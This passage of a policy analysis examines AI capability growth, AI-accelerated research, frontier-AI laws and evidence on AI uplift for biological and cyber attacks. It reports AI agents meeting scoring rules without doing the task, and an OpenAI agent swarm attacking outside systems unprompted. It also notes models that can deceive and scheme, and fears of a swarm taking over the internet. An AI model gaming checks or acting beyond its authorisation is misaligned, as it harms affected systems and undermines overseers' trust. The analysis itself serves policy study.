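In the steady exponential model, capability multiplies by the same factor in every period. Companies keep spending more on compute, and their models improve in line with "scaling laws", which relate compute to performance. AI may help with research in this model too, but only enough to offset the research's growing difficulty. In the spring of 2026, Benjamin Todd, who founded the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, weighed this model against acceleration in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and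 thought it too early to tell which was right. The strongest sign of acceleration was a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain its performance.

"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes AI as a technology that is invented quickly but spreads slowly. It separates the invention of AI methods from the building of useful products and from their adoption by people and organizations. Adoption depends on how quickly companies reorganize work, regulators approve new uses and people learn when to trust a system. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings and production around them. This view concerns AI's effects on the world, so it is compatible with either of the other two models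 of capability. A person can accept that test scores are rising exponentially and still expect the economy to change slowly.

### What the benchmark measures

The best-known measure of growth in AI capabilities is the "time horizon" published by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It also pays skilled professionals to attempt most of these tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. Human time serves here as a measure of a task's difficulty, and the agent usually finishes several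 times faster.

METR's estimate of the horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a later fit of about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days.

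It is hard to tell from these figures whether progress accelerated during 2026, because the test can no longer reliably measure the best models. Lee notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes because the agent had met the scoring rule without properly doing the task.

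Critics dispute what the horizon means. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the tasks contrived and the sample of human professionals small and biased. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than most real work and that it compares agents with people who are new to a project. But these objections mostly concern how long the horizon is, not how fast it grows. METR finds that requiring 80% success makes the horizon much shorter, but that it still grows at nearly the same rate.

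### What developers measure inside their laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers delegated to them. From March to October, the share that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Part of the rise may not be a gain in capability, because researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that their choices may have changed as the models improved.

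Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that benchmarks are misleading. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than those projections did.

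The two readings of OpenAI's data can be reconciled. Success falls only gradually as tasks get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles, so an agent can fail at many short tasks and still finish a good number of long ones. An 80% threshold reflects the failures, and a 50% threshold the long successes. Naam's figures are good evidence that agents cannot yet work unsupervised, but weaker evidence that they don't speed up research, since a researcher can check the output and discard the failures.

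More help from AI agents doesn't necessarily make better models arrive sooner. By October, each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays a day, 11 times as much as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Model progress appears to have sped up far less. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, but the two cover different periods.

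Most of the ideas behind new AI models still come from people. OpenAI's staff credited humans with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Infobae reports that some researchers developed ideas for November's GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks between August and October reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's capability index, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not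 cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

The estimate is uncertain, however. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other laboratories' models. Naam points out that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the frontier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the reasoning.

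Measures of individual productivity are even less reliable. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. But METR (2026) found that AI made experienced programmers take 19% longer on tasks in an early 2025 trial. METR has also found developers' own estimates of their speed-up quite unreliable. In a follow-up, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval included no effect. The true gain could be larger, because the experiment lost some of the developers and tasks likely to benefit most.

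Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that lines of code per engineer per day rose eightfold, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculates that, if the new code is as good as the old, the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

AI agents working alone have done much less. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 successive improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%, and that human experts would spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The models tested are not the newest.

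Together, the measurements support steady exponential growth in benchmark performance and a real but uncertain acceleration in at least one laboratory. They don't yet show that AI can sustain the acceleration by itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz extrapolates from METR's findings that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

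### How much changes while legislators write a law

California legislators introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The governor vetoed it, and legislators tried again with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, 23 months after they introduced SB 1047. If capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(23/d) over those 23 months. The table applies the same calculation to two other intervals. The middle column uses METR's doubling time since 2023.

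| Interval | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 introduced to SB 53 in force (23 months) | about 10-fold | about 41-fold | about 54-fold |
| Illinois law enacted to first audits (18 months) | about 6-fold | about 18-fold | about 23-fold |
| Longest single emergency order under the FRONTIER Act (90 days) | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.7-fold |

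Metavert's interval of 104 to 158 days for the doubling time implies that task length grew between 22-fold and 106-fold over the 23 months of legislative history. If the whole frontier sped up 1.9 times, as METR estimates Anthropic did, and if the gain carried over fully to task length, the doubling time would fall to about 69 days, and task length would grow more than a thousandfold over the same period. Neither condition is established, and METR's tests could not measure horizons that long. But the calculation shows why people who expect acceleration put little faith in a law that needs a second attempt.

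Danger may stay low for years and then jump when models pass some threshold, such as the ability to find serious software flaws unaided, so a 41-fold longer time horizon does not mean 41 times the danger. The growth factor only indicates how different the models may be by the time a rule applies to them.

Some parts of a law go out of date faster than others. Newer frontier models still exceed the compute threshold that California first used in SB 1047, although reaching a given capability takes less compute over time. Under SB 53, each company sets and revises its own danger thresholds, so the thresholds can keep up with new models, but the companies also decide what counts as keeping up. The FRONTIER Act would give more of that judgment to outside verifiers and the commerce secretary, who could respond to a new model without waiting for Congress.

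### Which measures suit which expectations

Disclosure makes the most sense if legislators have time to learn from it. If capabilities grow steadily, they might see a few rounds of reports and amend the law once or twice before models become much more dangerous. If growth accelerates sharply, the evidence may arrive too late to use.

Mandatory testing with a power to block has the advantage when a particular danger is near and testers know how to recognize it, because it can act on one model within weeks. It needs a standard for which results are acceptable, and a remedy the developer can apply before trying again.

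Limits on the pace of AI development become attractive when safety research can't keep up. If that research takes years and capabilities double every few months, a developer whose model fails a safety test could patch the visible problem and release the model without anyone really understanding it. Slowing all the leading developers would give the research time to catch up, but it would also delay the benefits of better models.

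If AI is adopted slowly, rules on how it is used can address much of the risk. A hospital regulator can decide when AI may prescribe drugs, and a power company can decide what its AI agents may control, without predicting the next model's test scores. Narayanan and Kapoor favor such rules, along with efforts to build resilience and gather better evidence about how AI fails. They oppose drastic restrictions on who may build advanced models, partly because concentrating the technology in a few companies could make society less resilient.

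### How one supporter changed his mind

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved through three of these four approaches in about a year and has explained each step. In 2025 he backed transparency. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, gives his reasons. In 2023 and 2024 he already thought that AI might eventually help to make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He thought a detailed law could have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. Under Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, he had seen that requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. He had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for the same reason. Anthropic instead supported SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois.

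He argued that by June 2026 the risks had become definite enough for binding rules. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed the cybersecurity world. He proposed regulating frontier models somewhat like the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified third parties would test them for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks, with protections against political favoritism. He still advised against going further at that point because he thought policy should address the dangers then emerging.

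Amodei went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. And in July, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet. He therefore proposed three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordinated limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

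Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about how advanced systems go wrong, so researchers would have had little use for the extra time. Current models can deceive and scheme well enough for researchers to study that behavior, and he thinks one or two more years of this work could greatly reduce the risk. His argument depends on safety researchers using the delay well, and he gives little evidence that they would.

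In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit the models to tests and audits, and give evaluators ongoing access inside the company. The law would also limit the speed of AI-driven research, so that AI could not take over its own development entirely, and slow progress at the frontier as a whole.

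He still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

Each change followed new evidence about the danger or the speed, though critics also suspect commercial motives. The evidence was stronger for the June position than for the September claim about speed. METR's later investigation supports Amodei's claim about Anthropic, but OpenAI's index shows a much smaller acceleration than his description of the whole industry suggests. The episode also shows how slowly law can move, since the transparency laws that Anthropic supported in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027, seven months after Amodei called for going beyond transparency.

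Other developers have taken similar positions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules shortly before Amodei's September essay (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with it.

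METR's work at Anthropic also shows what outside evaluators might add to written disclosures. METR compared the company's public August risk report with internal data and found that the report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in METR's own report, arguing that details of what drives the acceleration could help other companies go faster. If he is right, full public disclosure of recursive self-improvement could worsen the danger it is meant to reveal. Giving evaluators or officials confidential access avoids that problem but requires the public to trust them.

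### How a limit on pace could work

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast of rapid self-improvement, published more specific proposals in August 2026. As Gan summarizes them, laboratories would have to reserve minimum shares of their compute for customers and for transparent safety research. The proposals would also limit the model laboratories could use for research and cap the risk they could run in any month. In Gan's equation, reserving compute for other purposes lowers x, the share used for capability research. Limiting the research model affects φ, because it stops a laboratory from using its newest system to build the next one.

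Gan's analysis shows why slower AI development is not automatically safer. He divides the danger into "step risk", which comes with each gain in capability however long it takes, and "state risk", which accumulates every month that a dangerous system exists. Slowing down leaves step risk unchanged and prolongs exposure to state risk. It reduces total risk only if safety knowledge grows enough in the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

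One simulation starts with a laboratory that uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Shifting some compute from customers to safety research, with the largest shift early, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower, without delaying capability growth. The best rule tested that also slowed capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. The starting probabilities are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that limiting the pace of capability research may matter less than requiring more compute for safety.

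That result depends on how a laboratory divides its compute. Capability research becomes the better source of safety compute when it uses more than about 64% of the total. In one laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, so on those figures regulators should take the compute from capability research and accept slower progress. They would also have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which is difficult because the same experiment can serve both. The model also limits the delay at any level of capability to 12 months, to represent a rival that could overtake the laboratory.

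### Capability and the power to cause harm

Narayanan and Kapoor would question the starting point of these calculations. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. An AI that can plan a cyberattack still needs network access, and one that can design a pathogen still needs somebody with a laboratory. People can withhold permissions, monitor the system and strengthen the targets. On this view, a doubling of the time horizon is weak evidence of greater danger unless someone gives the system more access or the defenses fail to improve.

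The distinction helps correct forecasts that predict disaster directly from benchmark results, but it is less reassuring where adoption is fast. AI companies use new models internally without waiting for regulators or retraining a reluctant workforce, as the elevenfold rise in OpenAI's agent use since May shows. Criminals can also adopt new models without an institution's approval.

The unreliability of AI agents also protects people more from some attacks than from others. An agent that finishes a third of its long assignments would be too unreliable for most jobs, but an attacker who can send it against hundreds of computer networks needs only a few successes. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen has fewer attempts, and each failure uses up time and materials. The same growth in capability could therefore raise the risk of a cyberattack well before it raises the risk of a biological one.

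## Would the laws make an AI-assisted biological attack less likely?

A biological attack takes a chain of steps, and an attacker who fails at one usually fails altogether. The attacker must want to cause mass death, know which pathogen to use and how to make it, obtain the materials, have the skill to do the laboratory work, produce enough of the pathogen, and release it before anyone intervenes. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's research on AI and biotechnology, says getting information out of a model is only "one small step" along this path.

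AI could ease some steps of an attack more than others. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) identifies three barriers that AI might lower for a lone attacker: finding a pathogen that could cause an epidemic, learning to make it, and planning the operation. A chatbot cannot supply the materials or do the physical work, and it probably has less effect on intent. Such attacks have been rare partly because few people who intend them have the expertise. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the fear that AI will provide some of that expertise.

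The dispute is about marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that from search engines, textbooks and other existing tools. A model that helps with one step of an attack raises marginal risk only if that step was holding attackers back. SB 53's exclusion for information that was already public rests on the same idea.

### What the uplift studies found

The most widely used written test is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which has 322 questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. Leading virologists who took portions of it averaged 22%, while the latest models in the spring of 2026 scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. METR notes that a year earlier, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties. The test excludes explicitly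 hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners can use that knowledge by giving written and programming tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. With AI models, participants were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks for which expert scores existed, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the beginners had ample time. The models often did better alone than when a beginner was using them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite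 the models' safeguards.

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, worked in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-six were assigned to use the internet alone, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Both groups worked without human guidance on a series of tasks that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus.

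Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

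The trial's designers expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. It is therefore stronger evidence against a very large effect from those models than against a moderate one.

### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

One explanation for the gap is that experts write the test questions. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the work is also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

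Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that bad advice was partly to blame for beginners' failures. Many people had taken the trial as proof that the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill. Before one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, a step they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right pieces, but many had requested several and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

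Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much current models can help a beginner. Better advice would not have guaranteed success, though, since some participants who chose the wrong DNA might have failed later anyway.

### What developers and governments report

Amazon ran a larger study of planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 527 non-experts to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale,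 both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan.

The model provided no material uplift in biology, although experts rated 19% of its assistance there as equal to expert teaching. Only the radiological plans met the standard. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in follow-up tests the model no longer exceeded the threshold. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

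More worryingly, Anthropic judged that its own model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic had made the same judgment about the earlier Mythos 5, but said the judgment was much less clear than for previous models and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

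The two companies' findings don't necessarily conflict. They tested different models, and Amazon asked for a measured improvement while Anthropic made a precautionary judgment. Anthropic's judgment may rest on limited evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the key evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria, according to Hindustan Times. This is one of the clearest findings a government has published, but like most of the evidence on what models can write, it doesn't show what a reader could do with the text.

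### How much could safeguards achieve?

In 2025, researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it is that people will cause an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes their answers.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
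|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same influenza scenario, with safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The study's 0.4% figure is for the influenza scenario, so the difference between it and the 1.5% figure does not measure the effect of safeguards. In that scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the safeguards remove 0.85 of them, or almost nine-tenths.

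That estimate assumes a demanding set of measures. The most capable models would have closed weights, so that nobody could download and alter them. Their developers would protect them against jailbreaks, and the major economies would require DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders. The estimate covers all these measures together, so it doesn't show how much the model safeguards contribute.

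None of the three state laws requires any of this. SB 53, for example, sets no standard for resisting jailbreaks, lets companies release model weights, and does not apply to DNA suppliers. The 0.85 points are therefore closer to an upper limit on the laws' effect than to an estimate of it. If, for illustration, a law made the whole package ten percentage points more likely, the annual risk would fall by 0.085 points, or about 1 in 1,200. Each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, so this would save at least 85 lives a year on average. But ten points is a generous assumption, because the laws don't regulate DNA suppliers.

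In a later survey, reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues counted accidental releases as human-caused. Their baseline therefore also includes accidents at established laboratories, which safeguards on chatbots would do little to prevent.

Their survey shows how hard forecasting is in this field. They asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict the Active Site trial. The median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists expected 40%, and the generalist forecasters came closest with 16%. After the respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The respondents said that a future trial in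 which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25% would move that estimate to 0.7%.

The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. By April 2025, o3 had matched a top team of virologists, which most participants in the first study had not expected until after 2030. By their own reasoning, the risk should then have been near 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues surveyed the second group after that result, it still put a similar risk at 0.3%. The respondents and definitions differed somewhat, but people seem to change their estimates less after a test result than they say they will beforehand.

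Righetti got figures of a similar size by modeling the attack itself. He considered only lone attackers, and assumed that AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped attackers plan. The annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The number of people capable of engineering a virus would grow about elevenfold, but the risk would grow only about sevenfold, because Righetti assumed that the newly capable people would be less likely to try than trained biologists. His 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, so reasonable people could disagree about the risk by a factor of almost 90, even before considering the effect of any law.

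### Is laboratory skill the real barrier?

Sceptics argue that these estimates overstate how much models help. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the research immature and often speculative, and called for a sound threat model and tests that match it. Much better studies have appeared since, but the call for a complete threat model still applies, because the best laboratory trial left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants practiced separate tasks without combining them into one project.

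The sceptics' strongest point is about tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to put into words. Virologists take years to learn to see why an experiment has failed, and no chatbot can teach that in a paragraph. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that the term groups together very different skills. Beginners can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, while learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years, and Jia and colleagues argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only the basics.

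The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Within eight weeks, more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard for novices. However, very few people in either group completed the whole sequence. Individual skills seem easier to learn than sceptics suggest, but performing every step correctly in sequence remains difficult, and a real attack would involve steps that the trial left out.

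Another objection is that the information is already public. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said this in April 2026, after biosecurity experts had shown *The New York Times* chatbot conversations about obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. One of those experts, David Relman of Stanford, said the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. Zhang and colleagues' results support him. Their control group could use the whole internet and still did about a quarter as well, so public information can still be out of a beginner's practical reach. But the tasks were written, so the results do not show that the same facts would have led to success in a laboratory.

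### Screening DNA orders

Many sceptics would rather control the materials needed for an attack. Companies that make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories can check whether an order matches a known dangerous sequence and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. This form of resilience also works against a buyer who used no AI.

The United States does not require screening. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump tied federal research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. This leaves out buyers who don't depend on that funding. The Belfer Center at Harvard recommends screening all orders, including private ones, with customer checks and mandatory reporting when a customer fails them. However, CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that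 comparing orders with a list of known threats will probably miss some future AI-made designs, because a new sequence may not resemble anything on the list.

CSIS treats model safeguards and DNA screening as complementary choke points. Guerra's team at RAND describes four layers: limiting access to dangerous information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse early, and responding to and tracing attacks quickly enough to deter them. If two layers each stopped half of all attackers independently, together they would stop three-quarters. In practice, the gain would be smaller, because an attacker who can get around one layer is more likely than average to get around another.

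Supporters of early action also stress the small chance of an extreme outcome. Righetti's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths if an attack grew into an epidemic, so even a low annual probability means thousands of expected deaths a year. For a related reason, GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

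Precaution can also hinder useful research, though. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's Fable 5 hands a very broad range of biology questions to an older, weaker model. Some of the people asking those questions are presumably working on medicines. A law that rewards visible caution could make this worse if nobody measures the lost research.

### What the evidence implies for the laws

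The **covered share** is high for an attacker who needs the best chatbot, because a few large companies make those. It is much lower for an attacker for whom an open-weight model is good enough. RAND tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable to frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove. The laws also don't cover specialized biological models, which design proteins or genomes and are not general-purpose. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) finds that the safety methods developed for chatbots transfer poorly to these biological models. The biological models probably matter more to trained biologists than to the novices in most uplift studies.

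**Detection** is better for this pathway than for many others, because developers know roughly what to look for and already have tests. The quick tests measure what a model knows. Laboratory trials of people using the models take months, and the models in Active Site's trial were out of date by the time it published the results in February 2026. GovAI suggests running a trial every six months. SB 53 does not require trials, but its transparency reports give reviewers such as MCNAIR something to examine.

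The laws seem to contribute least at the **action** step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a beginner. The law might still stop a company from quietly abandoning a safeguard under commercial pressure, or push a less careful developer to adopt one. Either effect would help, but would fall short of the package that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts assessed.

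**Displacement**, in which attackers switch to tools the laws don't cover, matters less when the covered models are much better than the alternatives. In the 2025 trial, people without any AI did about as well as people with it, so an attacker refused by a chatbot would have lost little by using a search engine instead. That loss will grow as the covered models give better laboratory advice, unless open-weight models improve just as fast. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would also affect attackers who switch models or never use one, but none of the three state laws requires it.

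## Would the laws make large AI-enabled cyberattacks less likely?

Like a biological attack, a large cyberattack takes several steps. The attacker finds a software flaw, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), enters a network, spreads to critical machines, and does damage faster than the victims can contain it. An attacker with a stolen password can skip the first two steps. IT-Online's *AI-enabled attacks drive ransomware surge* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Fortinet that most confirmed cloud break-ins in 2025 began with stolen, exposed or misused credentials. The largest attacks usually exploit something that many organizations share, such as an operating system or a common supplier.

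Defenders also start by searching for flaws. If a software maker finds a flaw first, it can write a patch that protects everyone who installs it, no matter which AI model an attacker has. Skill at writing exploits helps defenders too, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows which flaws to fix first. But announcing a flaw tells attackers where to look. In one case, Fortinet saw attempts to exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure.

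### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in an operating system known for its security for 27 years.

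Independent tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) broadly support Anthropic's account. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend AISI had estimated in February, in which the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

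The simulated network was an easier target than many real ones because AISI gave the model access at the start, nobody defended the network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The results are good evidence about attacks on small, poorly defended companies but weak evidence about attacks on a large bank.

Mythos Preview's advance was clearer in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, and put the model seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organizations reached 3.6 times its 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and Anthropic alone had committed up to $100 million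 in credits. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

### How attackers have used AI so far

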